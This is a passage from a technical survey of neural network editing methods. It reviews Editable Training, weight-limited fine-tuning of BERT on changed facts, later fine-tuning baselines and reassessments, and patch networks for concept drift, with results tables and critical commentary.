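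After an edit, every image therefore receives the same added vector, much like changing that layer's constant terms. Even so, the drawdown was only 1.06%, which is worse than the best gradient-based result but better than the result with the penalty. Sinitsin and colleagues also found this variant simpler to implement. Its encoder does in one pass what the gradient editor does in several steps, so the variant resembles later editors that use a trained network to produce the correction.

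They also compared Editable Training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which they corrected by relabelling stored examples instead of changing weights.

This evaluation favours Editable Training in one respect. The edits used in training and in testing both assigned labels drawn uniformly from the ten classes, so the network was tested on the same kind of edit it was trained on, with new images. The CIFAR-10 results do not show how it would handle other kinds of edits.

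### What the edited networks have in common

To see how Editable Training changed which predictions an edit disturbs, Sinitsin and colleagues made 4,500 edits to networks trained with and without it. For each edit, they computed the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the edit on each of the 10,000 test images. This gave each edit a profile of 10,000 numbers, and two edits have similar profiles if they disturb the same images.

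Sinitsin and colleagues then used t-SNE, a method that places similar profiles close together on a flat map. For the ordinary network, edits to images from the same class landed near one another, consistent with the damage they do within that class. For the prepared network, the clusters depended on both the original class and the requested class, and many edits mixed together in the middle of the map. They hypothesise that the prepared network represents images in a way that makes an edit affect other images of the same original class less.

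They also used singular value decomposition to break the profiles down into independent patterns and measure how much of the variation each one explains. They concluded from the result that Editable Training uses more of the network's capacity.

The hypothesis about classes is plausible and consistent with the lower drawdown. The conclusion about capacity is weaker, because if preparation removes the largest shared pattern of damage, the remaining small changes will spread over many patterns whether or not the network uses more of its capacity. A t-SNE map can also distort the distances between groups, so it is more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them.

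### Fine-tuning ImageNet networks

Training a large classifier from scratch to make it easier to edit is often impractical. On ImageNet, Sinitsin and colleagues instead fine-tuned two publicly available networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper DenseNet-169, with the editing terms added. For L_base they used the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks' predictions, to preserve the original behaviour. The fine-tuning took less than 48 hours on one consumer graphics card, and a single edit took less than 150 milliseconds.

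They tried editing either the third chain of layers, as on CIFAR-10, or an extra block of two dense layers. They added this block after the last of the convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns.

Imitating the original network had an unexpected benefit. It lowered the test error by itself, an effect known from earlier work on self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another network of the same design. Sinitsin and colleagues therefore added a control that they fine-tuned by distillation alone, without the editing terms. Each network then received 1,000 edits with random target classes through the RMSProp editor, and they measured drawdown on 50,000 validation images:

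| Network | Preparation | Layers edited | Test error | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | Chain 3 | 30.95% | 3.89% |
| ResNet-18 | None | Extra block, random weights | 30.95% | 9.18% |
| ResNet-18 | Distillation | Extra block | 30.75% | 2.80% |
| ResNet-18 | Editable | Chain 3 | 30.53% | 3.78% |
| ResNet-18 | Editable | Extra block | 30.61% | 0.57% |
| DenseNet-169 | None | Chain 3 | 25.49% | 5.20% |
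| DenseNet-169 | None | Extra block, random weights | 25.47% | 9.05% |
| DenseNet-169 | Distillation | Extra block | 24.33% | 1.67% |
| DenseNet-169 | Editable | Chain 3 | 24.32% | 4.47% |
| DenseNet-169 | Editable | Extra block | 24.38% | 0.96% |

At least 99.8% of the edits succeeded in every row, so the networks differ mainly in how much damage the edits did. On ResNet-18, drawdown fell from 3.89% for the original network to 0.57% for the best prepared one, and on DenseNet-169 it fell from 5.20% to 0.96%.

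Editable Training accounts for only part of this reduction in drawdown. On ResNet-18, adding the extra block and distilling reduced drawdown to 2.80%, and the editing terms produced the remaining reduction, about two thirds of the total. On DenseNet-169, the distilled extra block alone reduced drawdown to 1.67%, and the editing terms contributed only about a sixth of the total reduction. Adding a block to edit near the end of the network, and training it until it fits in with the other layers, seems to reduce drawdown considerably even without practising edits during training.

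On the existing third chain, Editable Training hardly helped ResNet-18, where drawdown went from 3.89% to 3.78%, and it helped DenseNet-169 only a little. This is puzzling because preparing the same chain had halved the damage on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is the learning rate of the fine-tuning. Sinitsin and colleagues set it to 0.00001 for the existing layers, a hundredth of the 0.001 they used for the extra block. The CIFAR-10 network was also trained to be editable from the start, whereas the ImageNet networks had already learned their features. The third chain may have changed too little to become more editable. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about the best place for an edit than the table suggests.

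### Correct labels for difficult photographs

To test more realistic requests, Sinitsin and colleagues made 1,000 edits, each assigning the true label to one photograph from the Natural Adversarial Examples. The pre-trained network classified fewer than 1% of these photographs correctly.

The test also compared networks trained with three kinds of rehearsed requests. The first kind used random labels, as before. The second used ordinary ImageNet photographs with "matched ranks". Sinitsin and colleagues recorded how highly the network ranked the true class of each difficult photograph, then sampled target labels with the same distribution of ranks, so plausible wrong labels came up more often than absurd ones. The third kind used 6,500 of the difficult photographs themselves, none of which appeared in the test.

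| Preparation | Test error | Drawdown | Net change in errors per edit, of 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99% | 4.54% | 2,270 |
| Distillation only | 30.75% | 1.62% | 810 |
| Editable, random labels | 30.79% | 0.314% | 157 |
| Editable, matched ranks | 30.76% | 0.146% | 73 |
| Editable, difficult photographs | 30.86% | 0.167% | 84 |

All the edits succeeded. Training on random labels carried over well to these more realistic corrections, which did a fifth as much damage as they did with distillation alone. This largely addresses the concern that the network can handle only the kind of edit it was trained on. Matching the ranks halved the remaining damage.

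Training on the difficult photographs themselves brought no further gain, which surprised Sinitsin and colleagues. The results differed from those with matched ranks by about ten images in 50,000, so it would be unwise to call either method better. A developer therefore seems to need only a rough idea of how wrong the network will be, not examples of its actual mistakes.

Even in the best result, correcting the classification of one photograph changes the number of errors on ordinary photographs by about 73. That may be acceptable when the mistake is dangerous, but it is hard to justify for a routine error unless the correction also fixes similar photographs.

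### Similar images and repeated edits

Sinitsin and colleagues tested whether corrections generalise to similar images. They paired each of the 1,000 difficult photographs with the test-set image whose features in a separate network, InceptionV3, were most similar. They made five slightly altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it, and edited the network on the five versions of the difficult photograph. They then counted how often the network gave the edited class to the five versions of the matching image.

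The network prepared with random labels did so in 86.7% of cases, and the one with matched ranks did so in 85.9%, so the prepared networks did not become as narrow as a lookup table. Since overall drawdown was so low, the edits must have affected close neighbours strongly and nearly everything else weakly, as edits should.

Sinitsin and colleagues give no matching figure for an ordinarily trained network, so it is unclear whether Editable Training improves, preserves or reduces transfer. The test also counts agreement with the edited class, but photographs that are similar in InceptionV3 may not show the same kind of thing. Natural Adversarial Examples are difficult partly because they resemble other classes. If the nearest neighbour of a misclassified dragonfly is a photograph of a manhole cover, labelling the manhole cover "dragonfly" would count as a success in this test but as an error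 for locality.

They also applied several edits in a row and report that the method still works, although the network was trained only on single edits. The objective gives no particular reason to expect earlier corrections to last, because L_loc protects predictions on inputs from the data in general and gives no special weight to photographs that have already been corrected. One could train on sequences of edits instead, with a loss term for the earlier requests, but each training step would then have to backpropagate through more gradient steps.

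### German–English translation

The objective requires only a model trained by gradient descent and a differentiable constraint l_e, so it is not limited to images. Sinitsin and colleagues also applied it to a Transformer that translates German into English.

An edit request here consists of a German sentence, a wanted translation and a list of alternatives that the wanted translation must outrank. For training, the alternatives were the 32 most likely translations found by searching an ordinarily trained model. The wanted translation was randomly sampled from the same model, with the probabilities flattened somewhat so that less likely wordings appeared more often. These requests are closer to real corrections than random image labels are, because the wanted output is usually a possible translation.

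A translation model predicts one word piece at a time, each from the source sentence and the pieces before it, so the locality term L_loc also needed a small change. It averages the KL divergence over every position in the translation. The editor changed only the last layer of the decoder, the part of the model that produces the translation.

The measure of quality was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human reference translations.

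| Training | Editor's learning rate | BLEU before edits | BLEU drawdown | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 34.77 | 0.76 | 2.35 |
| Editable | 0.001 | 34.80 | 0.35 | 3.07 |
| Editable | 0.0003 | 34.81 | 0.17 | 5.5 |

At the same learning rate, Editable Training cut the damage from 0.76 to 0.35 without reducing translation quality. A lower learning rate cut it further, to 0.17, but this drop is harder to attribute to Editable Training. Smaller steps are less likely to overshoot the point where the constraint holds, which should also help an ordinary model. Sinitsin and colleagues give no result for the ordinary model at the lower rate, so the comparison at the same rate is better evidence of the method's effect.

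### What the preparation costs

The most basic drawback of Editable Training is that it changes the base model before anyone requests a correction. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it cannot guarantee the same predictions as the original network. On ImageNet, the imitation loss keeps the two networks' predictions close but not identical. It also requires the original network's outputs during training, usually from a second copy held in memory.

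Drawdown does not measure changes caused by the preparation itself, because it compares the edited network with the prepared one and not with the original. The test error is only partly reassuring. ResNet-18's error fell from 30.95% to 30.61% with the extra block, but many individual predictions could have changed, some becoming correct and others wrong, to produce that small improvement. An organisation that has already checked a network's behaviour in detail would have to check it again after the preparation.

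This training also requires predicting what later edits will look like, because the network rehearses a sample of them. The matched-rank experiment shows that a better guess can halve the damage, though even a crude guess worked well for a classifier with a fixed list of classes. It is less obvious how to sample possible corrections for a model that outputs free text, although the translation experiment offers one way to do so for a narrow task.

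The preparation also applies to only one network, so anyone who replaces the base model has to repeat it. A separate editor could in principle learn to serve several base models, as Mitchell and colleagues note. This difference matters more as models grow. The preparation took less than two days on one graphics card for an image classifier, but specialised training of a large language model is a much bigger undertaking.

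All the results above come from the method's developers. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues released code for the CIFAR-10, ImageNet and translation experiments, which makes them easier to repeat. In a later comparison of repair methods, You and colleagues tested the method independently.

Later work on image models also used rehearsal, but to train a separate network. For vision Transformers, Yang and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network whose output controls another network, to choose which weights an edit should change. They trained it on images made with CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. In 2024 they described the editing of vision Transformers as still largely unexplored. Most editing research since Editable Training had focused on language models.

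## Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight may move

Editable Training has to happen before anyone requests a correction. Zhu and colleagues instead take a model that has already been trained and fine-tune it, keeping the weights within a fixed distance of their original values. Theirs was the first of these studies to target facts stored in text models. They wanted to address outdated facts, private information that a model has memorised by accident, and biases it has picked up from its training text.

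### From a limit on loss to a limit on distance

Ideally, the model would learn the changed facts while its loss on all other facts barely rose. Zhu and colleagues write this as a constrained problem:

minimise (1/m) Σ L(x; θ), summed over the m examples x of changed facts

subject to (1/n) Σ [L(x′; θ) − L(x′; θ₀)] ≤ δ, summed over the n examples x′ of other facts

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights and δ is a small positive number. Unlike the locality requirement of Sinitsin and colleagues, this one has an upper limit, but the limit applies to the average increase in loss over the other examples. With 1,000 other examples and δ = 0.01, the total loss may rise by 10, which is enough for two answers to fall from near certainty to a probability below 1%.

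The constraint is expensive to enforce, because one of their two benchmarks has almost 1.3 million training examples and the loss on nearly all of them would have to stay under control throughout the edit. They therefore replace it with a limit on the weights:

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

In this version δ is a distance between weights and no longer an amount of loss. The justification is that the loss is continuous, so a small change in the weights causes a small change in the loss. If no weight moves by more than δ, then for small changes

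L(x′; θ) − L(x′; θ₀) ≲ δ Σᵢ |∂L/∂θᵢ|

where the sum runs over all the weights that may change. A single layer of BERT-Base, the smallest model in the study, has about 7 million weights, so the right-hand side can be large even when every term is tiny. The distance limit therefore does not guarantee the original constraint, and a workable δ has to come from experiments.

The two-input logistic model from earlier shows both ways the limit can fail. Its weights were (1, −1), and it gave the input (1, 2) a score of −1 when it should have been positive. If each weight may move by at most δ, that score can rise by at most 3δ, so any limit below 1/3 makes the correction impossible. With a limit just above 1/3, both weights have to move almost as far as they can. That raises the score of (2, 3) from −1 to about 0.67, which changes its class too. The limit restricts the size of an edit regardless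 of which inputs the edit affects. De Cao and colleagues later objected to weight-space limits on similar grounds.

### An Adam step followed by a projection

The algorithm is projected gradient descent. Each round takes an ordinary optimiser step and then moves the weights back to the nearest point inside the limit. Zhu and colleagues use Adam for the step:

1. Draw a batch of examples of the changed facts and compute the gradient g of the average loss.
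2. Update two running averages, m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
3. Take the step θ̃ = θ − η · [√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)] · m / √(v + ε), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of the step.
4. Project θ̃ back inside the limit, and use the result as the new θ.

The projection depends on how one measures distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single weight, so its projection clips each weight separately:

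θ₀ + min(max(θ̃ − θ₀, −δ), δ)

Suppose δ is 0.002 and a weight that started at 0.310 has reached 0.3135. It has moved by 0.0035, so the projection sets it to 0.312. A weight that has moved by only 0.001 stays where it is.

The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the whole change, and its projection shrinks every component by the same factor:

θ₀ + (θ̃ − θ₀) · min(δ / ‖θ̃ − θ₀‖₂, 1)

If two weights have changed by (0.003, 0.004), the L2 length of the change is 0.005. To meet an L2 limit of 0.002, the change is multiplied by 0.002/0.005 = 0.4, which gives (0.0012, 0.0016). Clipping the same change under an L∞ limit of 0.002 would give (0.002, 0.002), which points in a different direction from the original change.

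The same δ is far stricter under L2 than under L∞. With δ = 0.002, the L∞ limit lets all 7 million weights of a BERT-Base layer move by 0.002 each, but the L2 length of that change is about 5.3. Zhu and colleagues tried both norms and reported results with L∞ because they found it consistently more stable.

Both projections limit the distance from the original weights, not from the previous step's. They therefore cap the total drift however long training lasts, whereas a low learning rate only slows it. This suits a method without the stopping rule of Sinitsin and colleagues. To change 512 facts, for instance, training makes ten passes over the examples, or about 1,120 steps.

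### Allowing some weights to move further

The L∞ limit treats every weight alike, although some weights matter much more than others to the unchanged facts. Zhu and colleagues derive an alternative from a Taylor expansion of the original constraint. If the base model is already at a minimum of the loss on the other facts, the first-order term vanishes and the constraint becomes approximately

½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ Δθᵢ Δθⱼ ≤ δ

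where Δθ is the change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. For cross-entropy, they identify H with the Fisher information, the quantity behind the importance scores in elastic weight consolidation. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 100 and another a curvature of 1, with no interaction between them. If δ is 0.0002, the first weight may move by at most 0.002 on its own, and the second by 0.02.

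This limit follows the original constraint more closely, but the Fisher information is slow to compute because the calculation is hard to run in parallel across examples. They tried an approximation computed in batches of 128 examples, found that it did no better than the L∞ limit, and left the idea to later work. This result is fairly weak evidence against the idea, because a coarse approximation may lose much of the information about individual weights, and the derivation assumes a model already trained to a minimum on the facts in question, which is not true of every model they edited.

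### Two benchmarks of changed facts

Zhu and colleagues built their tests from two existing collections, T-REx and zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Natalie Lowe, place of birth, Sydney), and comes with sentences or questions in which a mask hides the object.

Changing a fact means replacing its object with another that occurs with the same relation, drawn according to its frequency in the training set. For example, Sydney might become London. The replacement applies to every training and test example of that fact.

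| | T-REx | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,282,567 | 197,829 |
| Facts in the training set | 34,039 | 147,905 |
| Test questions | 34,039 | 59,527 |
| Form of the training examples | Wikipedia sentences | Questions |
| Form of the test questions | One template for each relation | Differently worded questions |
| Length of the answer | One word piece | Up to 20 word pieces, all of which must match |

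The test wording always differs from the training wording. For example, the model might learn the professional dancer Natalie Lowe's new birthplace from a Wikipedia sentence, then have to complete "Natalie Lowe was born in". A lookup table of the training sentences would therefore score zero, and accuracy on the changed facts measures reliability and generalisation together.

Accuracy on the other facts is a looser test of locality than agreement with the base model, because it compares the edited model's answers with the correct ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the two accuracies, and the authors chose δ to maximise it.

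### Changing 32 facts in BERT

Most of the experiments use BERT-Base, a Transformer with 110 million weights in 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, and without further training it answers 28.85% of the T-REx test questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the original T-REx facts raises this to 50.50%. Zhu and colleagues then changed 32 facts, fine-tuning one block at a time without any limit on the weights, and averaged the results over five runs:

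| Starting model | Block tuned | Changed facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0 | 75.00% | 0.30% |
| BERT-Base | 5 | 66.25% | 0.83% |
| BERT-Base | 11 | 67.50% | 0.49% |
| BERT-Base fine-tuned on T-REx | 0 | 77.50% | 0.37% |
| BERT-Base fine-tuned on T-REx | 5 | 77.50% | 15.09% |
| BERT-Base fine-tuned on T-REx | 11 | 82.50% | 1.12% |

Freezing eleven of the twelve blocks does not protect the other facts on its own. With the L∞ limit, tuning the last block of the fine-tuned model gave 77.84% accuracy on the changed facts and 43.40% on the others. The limit preserved most of the model's accuracy on the other facts while reducing the number of changed facts learned by fewer than two out of 32.

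The remaining damage is large in absolute terms. Accuracy falls from 50.50% to 43.40% on about 34,000 facts, a net loss of roughly 2,400 correct answers, or 75 for each requested change.

BERT-Large, with 24 blocks and 340 million weights, did about as well. It reached 72.80% on the changed facts, while accuracy on the others fell from 51.39% to 44.70%. ALBERT-XXLarge did worse overall. It reached 75.42% on the changed facts, but accuracy on the others fell from 47.96% to 25.56%. All its blocks share one set of weights, so it is impossible to tune only one.

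### The choice of δ

A very small δ leaves the model almost unchanged, so it does not learn the new facts. A very large one amounts to having no limit. For block 0 of the BERT-Base model without T-REx fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues report results at three values:

| δ | Changed facts | Other facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% | 21.7% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% | 40.8% |
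| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% | 44.5% |

The average printed in the last row is 47.47%, but the two accuracies average 44.47%, so the first figure is probably a typo.

Of the three values of δ, 0.004 gives the highest average. Doubling δ from 0.002 to 0.004 corrects about four more of the 32 changed facts but loses nearly 2,000 of the others. The average still rises because it gives the 32 changed facts as much total weight as the other 34,000. That weighting may be right for urgent corrections, but it looks too favorable to the changed facts for routine updates, and somebody who valued every fact equally would not make these edits at all.

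### More facts and a different best block

Zhu and colleagues also changed larger sets of up to 2,048 facts. Performance declined as the sets grew, mostly on the unchanged facts. When they fine-tuned the best single block to change 512 facts, accuracy on the changed facts was 72.85%, close to its level with 32 changes, but accuracy on the unchanged facts fell to 21.06%. They attribute the decline to the limited capacity of a single block. The pattern on zsRE was similar.

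The best block also depended on the number of changes. In models already fine-tuned on the facts, the last block was best for changing a few facts and the first block for changing many, in both BERT-Base and BERT-Large. Without that fine-tuning, the first block was best even for 32 facts. In the early CIFAR-10 and vision Transformer results, by contrast, later layers worked better.

### Mixing in unchanged facts

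Since fine-tuning on the changed facts alone leads to forgetting, an obvious remedy is to include the other facts in the training. Zhu and colleagues tried batches in which half the examples came from changed facts and half from unchanged ones, with the L∞ limit still in place. For 512 changed facts the results were:

| Block tuned | Training batches | Changed facts | Other facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
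| 0 | Changed facts only | 72.85% | 21.06% | 47.0% |
| 0 | Mixed | 73.31% | 18.51% | 45.9% |
| 5 | Changed facts only | 71.09% | 16.19% | 43.6% |
| 5 | Mixed | 76.04% | 8.73% | 42.4% |
| 11 | Changed facts only | 69.86% | 14.71% | 42.3% |
| 11 | Mixed | 70.64% | 15.30% | 43.0% |

Mixing helped only in block 11, and the best average came from block 0 without it. The paper nevertheless describes mixing as a small improvement on the best results.

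They explain that the training as a whole is unbalanced even though each batch is balanced. In the steps it takes to make ten passes over the examples of changed facts, training covers only about a tenth of the examples of unchanged facts. Drawing batches at random from all the facts removes this bias, but then the model learns the changed facts no better than any others, at about 50%.

With only 32 changed facts, whether mixed batches are better depends on the scoring. They gave 74.31% on the changed facts and 46.47% on the others, against 77.84% and 43.40% without mixing. The average is slightly lower with mixing, at 60.39% instead of 60.62%. But mixing got only about one fewer changed fact right and preserved about 1,000 more of the others, so it may well be the better choice for someone who has the original examples.

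### A model with a separate memory for facts

If a model kept its facts in a table, one could simply edit the table. Facts as Experts, which Verga and colleagues published in 2020, adds such a memory of subject, relation and object triples to BERT-Base. Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts in its memory and then tried fine-tuning different parts of the model as well, with the usual limit:

| Weights fine-tuned | Changed facts | Other facts |
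|---|---|---|
| None, only the memory edited | 46.88% | 60.38% |
| Weights outside the Transformer | 75.00% | 57.38% |
| The same and a middle block | 78.12% | 45.22% |
| The same and the last block | 81.25% | 41.06% |
| All | 75.00% | 53.37% |

Editing the memory alone did no damage but changed fewer than half of the answers. The Transformer's weights still held the old facts, which conflicted with the new entries. Updating the weights outside the Transformer, which link the memory to the predictions, resolved most of the conflicts and lowered accuracy on the other facts by only three points.

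Zhu and colleagues conclude that a separate memory is not necessarily an advantage for changing facts. They base this on a comparison with BERT-Large, which they say can reach 77.50% on the changed facts with a drop of less than four points on the others. Those figures would give an average above 62%, but they list BERT-Large's best result as 58.75%, with a drop of 6.69 points. By the listed result, Facts as Experts learned slightly more of the changes, and its drop on the other facts was less than half as large. Their results support the need to update the weights as well as the memory, but not the claim that the memory brings no advantage. Zhu and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour memory, which performed poorly.

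### How the method became a standard baseline

Researchers have since used fine-tuning with this weight limit as a baseline for other editors. De Cao and colleagues compared KnowledgeEditor with it in 2021. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it under the name FT+L in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their own editor, ROME, changes one weight matrix in a middle layer so that the matrix returns new information about a given subject.

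Unlike the original method, Meng and colleagues' version changes one fact at a time and lets only one weight matrix in the first layer move. The limit is 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and 0.00005 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion. These limits are an eighth and an eightieth of the largest δ in the table above. Meng and colleagues chose the GPT-2 XL limit from three candidates, using 50 test records.

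They tested the editors on CounterFact, their own collection of false statements for a model to adopt. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. The same comparison on paraphrases measures generalisation. To measure locality, they use neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is true and should remain more likely. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

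| Model | Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning with limit | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning with limit | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
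| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The limit again protected other facts, but the model still gave the old answer to about half of the paraphrases. Part of this weakness probably comes from the training data rather than the limit. Zhu and colleagues trained on dozens of differently worded sentences for a typical T-REx fact, whereas this baseline was trained on a single prompt. The two fine-tuning rows also differ in the layer tuned, not only in the limit. Even so, in 2022 the baseline beat MEND on both models in the overall score, which combines the three measures.

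Later papers usually call the method FT-L, but some use that name for other methods. *DynEdit* (2026) uses it for fine-tuning the last layer through LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to the weights. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses it for training a single layer, explicitly without the limit. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues for plain fine-tuning, the procedure whose damage they set out to prevent. A poor score for "FT-L" is therefore not always evidence about the original method.

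FT-L also changes the loss. According to Yang and colleagues, whose 2025 study made repeated passes over all the edits instead of finishing them one by one, FT-L trains only on the last token, or word piece, of the answer. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) likewise describes it as computing the loss on one final token. By either account, most of a longer answer provides no training signal. This makes no difference on T-REx, where every answer is a single token, but it severely limits FT-L on longer answers.

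### Reassessing fine-tuning

By 2025, fine-tuning had a reputation for editing models poorly, and several groups investigated whether its implementations were the cause. Xiong and colleagues studied edits whose target is a passage of free text. They varied which part of the answer counted toward the loss, which layers and components could change, and whether the prompt followed the model's usual chat format.

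The choice of which tokens to include in the loss mattered most. In tests that tuned one matrix in one layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, training on the final token alone scored 37.55, and training on every token of the answer scored 85.09. Each score is the average of edit success, paraphrases and locality, using a measure of similarity in meaning. The best version, FT-UKE, outperformed AnyEdit, the strongest earlier editor for such text, by 6.78 points on average over two similarity measures. In 2026, *AnyEdit++* built on FT-UKE as an already strong method.

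However, FT-UKE's lead comes from paraphrases. It preserved unrelated answers (locality) less well than AnyEdit on three of the four combinations of model and test set. With Llama3 on one set, for example, it scored 81.11 for locality, while AnyEdit scored 86.24.

For short factual answers, Yang and colleagues used repeated passes to improve FT-M, a variant of FT-L that trains on the whole answer, on LLaMA-3-8B. On two other language models, switching from one edit at a time to repeated passes raised FT-M's success rate on 1,000 edits from 41% and 59% to more than 99%. FT-L's success rate stayed at or near zero under both schedules, which they attribute to its last-token loss.

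The finished method, LocFT-BF, combines repeated passes, batches of several edits, and a layer chosen by testing. After 3,000 zsRE edits with LocFT-BF, all three models gave the requested answer in about 99% of cases, while the best competing editor reached between 40% and 67%. On Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights, LocFT-BF made 100,000 edits with a success rate of 99.80%.

The original method by Zhu and colleagues already used repeated passes and batches, changing 512 facts in ten passes with batches of 128 examples. Later editing studies dropped this sound procedure. The 2025 work, LocFT-BF, restored it without the limit on the weights, and relies instead on the choice of layer and on batching to contain the damage.

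The case for this method is weakest on whether it limits side effects. Yang and colleagues measured these by average accuracy on five general tests, such as school mathematics and translation, rather than by locality. On Qwen2.5-72B, this average fell only from 64.84% to 62.54%. But such tests can miss much of the damage. Xiong and colleagues found that after FT-UKE edits, accuracy on a set of general multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.35 points, while the similarity between the edited and base models' answers to unrelated questions fell by almost 20 points.

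Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, retested LocFT-BF with locality included. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to each of two models, and "general ability" below is again an average over five general tests:

| Model | Editor | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 0.87 | 1.18 | 100 | 62.11 |
| Llama3-8B | FT-L | 1.37 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 15.07 |
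| Llama3-8B | LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
| Llama3-8B | KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 1.02 | 0.97 | 100 | 54.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FT-L | 19.83 | 11.17 | 1.77 | 14.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LocFT-BF | 99.63 | 55.20 | 8.13 | 50.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KLOD | 99.60 | 68.10 | 29.45 | 50.48 |

LocFT-BF learned nearly every edit, but almost none of its answers to the unrelated CounterFact prompts matched the base model's. Its locality was much better on zsRE, at 51.24 and 68.72. The general-ability score on Llama3 also fell by 20 points, whereas Yang and colleagues found almost no loss with the same layer and number of edits. Neither study explains this difference.

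KLOD, proposed by Jeong and colleagues, keeps the repeated passes but changes the loss. It stops raising the probability of the requested answer once it reaches 85%, much as Sinitsin and colleagues stop once a constraint holds. Two KL divergence terms then keep the other probabilities on the edited example close to those of the base model. Locality improved greatly, but more than half of the unrelated predictions still changed.

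The reassessments show that fine-tuning can reliably store thousands of facts when it trains on whole answers and revisits them. The old complaint about locality still holds. None of the reassessments adds the original weight limit to a properly trained fine-tuning method, so its value there is still unknown. Constrained fine-tuning is still used as a baseline for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) uses it because it is reproducible on such models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares it on one such model with an adapted version of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, and finds that MEMIT's edits carried over to paraphrases substantially better.

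## Keeping corrections outside the original weights

Instead of limiting how far the weights move, an editor can leave them all alone and put the correction in a separate component. The corrected system then has the form

F(x) = c(x), if g(x) = 1

F(x) = f(x), otherwise

Here f is the base model, c supplies corrected answers, and g is a gate that determines whether a correction applies to each input. A prediction can change only if its input opens the gate, so on a control set of unrelated inputs, the share of predictions that change is at most the share of inputs that open the gate. A lookup table has the narrowest gate, which opens only on exact matches. A gate that also opens on similar inputs lets corrections generalise, but it can open on inputs where the correction shouldn't apply.

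### An error detector and a patch network

Kauschke and Lehmann (2019), in *Towards Neural Network Patching*, applied this idea to concept drift, a change in the data after training. For example, a manufacturer may sell a new version of a machine, and the network that predicts failures of the old version becomes less accurate. The network may still be right about most inputs, so they keep it and learn where it goes wrong:

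1. When a batch of labelled data arrives, check which inputs the base model misclassifies, and train an error detector to predict this.
2. Train a small patch network to classify the inputs. It receives the activations of one inner layer of the base model, which lets it reuse features that the base model has already learned.
3. For each new input, run the detector. If it predicts an error, use the patch network's answer, and otherwise use the base model's.

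They tested the method on ten streams of images from two collections of handwriting, MNIST (digits) and NIST (digits and capital letters). Partway through each stream, the data change in one of five ways. The images are upside down and mirrored, they rotate further and further, new characters join the old ones, new characters take over the old labels, or new characters with new labels replace the old ones. The base models classified 94% to 99% of ordinary characters correctly. After the change, their accuracy ranged from 0%, when every class was new, to about 70%, when digits joined a stream of letters.

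The best layer for attaching the patch network depended on the type of base model. It was the first or second layer in fully connected networks, the last convolutional or pooling layer in convolutional networks, and the last residual block or pooling layer in residual networks. Kauschke and Lehmann's explanation is that the features must be general enough to be useful for the new data but specific enough to help tell characters apart. Fully connected layers become tied to the old classes early, whereas convolutional layers stay general for longer. Among 25 patch network designs, those with one hidden layer generally did best.

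The detector proved to be the weak point. In theory, a patch network trained only on the base model's errors has an easier task than one trained on everything. With an ideal detector that always picked whichever network was right, specialising in errors raised average accuracy from 92.42% to 95.68% on the stream where digits join letters. With a real detector, the advantage disappeared. The next table shows average accuracy after the change for a convolutional base model, in versions of this stream that differ in how many characters the base model already knew:

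| Base model alone | Patch network alone | Detector, patch trained on all inputs | Detector, patch trained on errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.11% | 86.60% | 85.46% | 82.24% |
| 48.85% | 89.11% | 87.72% | 84.88% |
| 69.86% | 91.44% | 91.55% | 90.35% |
| 90.29% | 91.79% | 93.06% | 92.85% |

A patch network trained only on errors is likely to fail when the detector wrongly sends it an input that the base model could have classified correctly. Training it on all inputs makes these detector mistakes less harmful. Even then, the detector helped only when the base model still classified at least roughly two thirds of the inputs correctly. Below that, sending every input to the patch network worked better.

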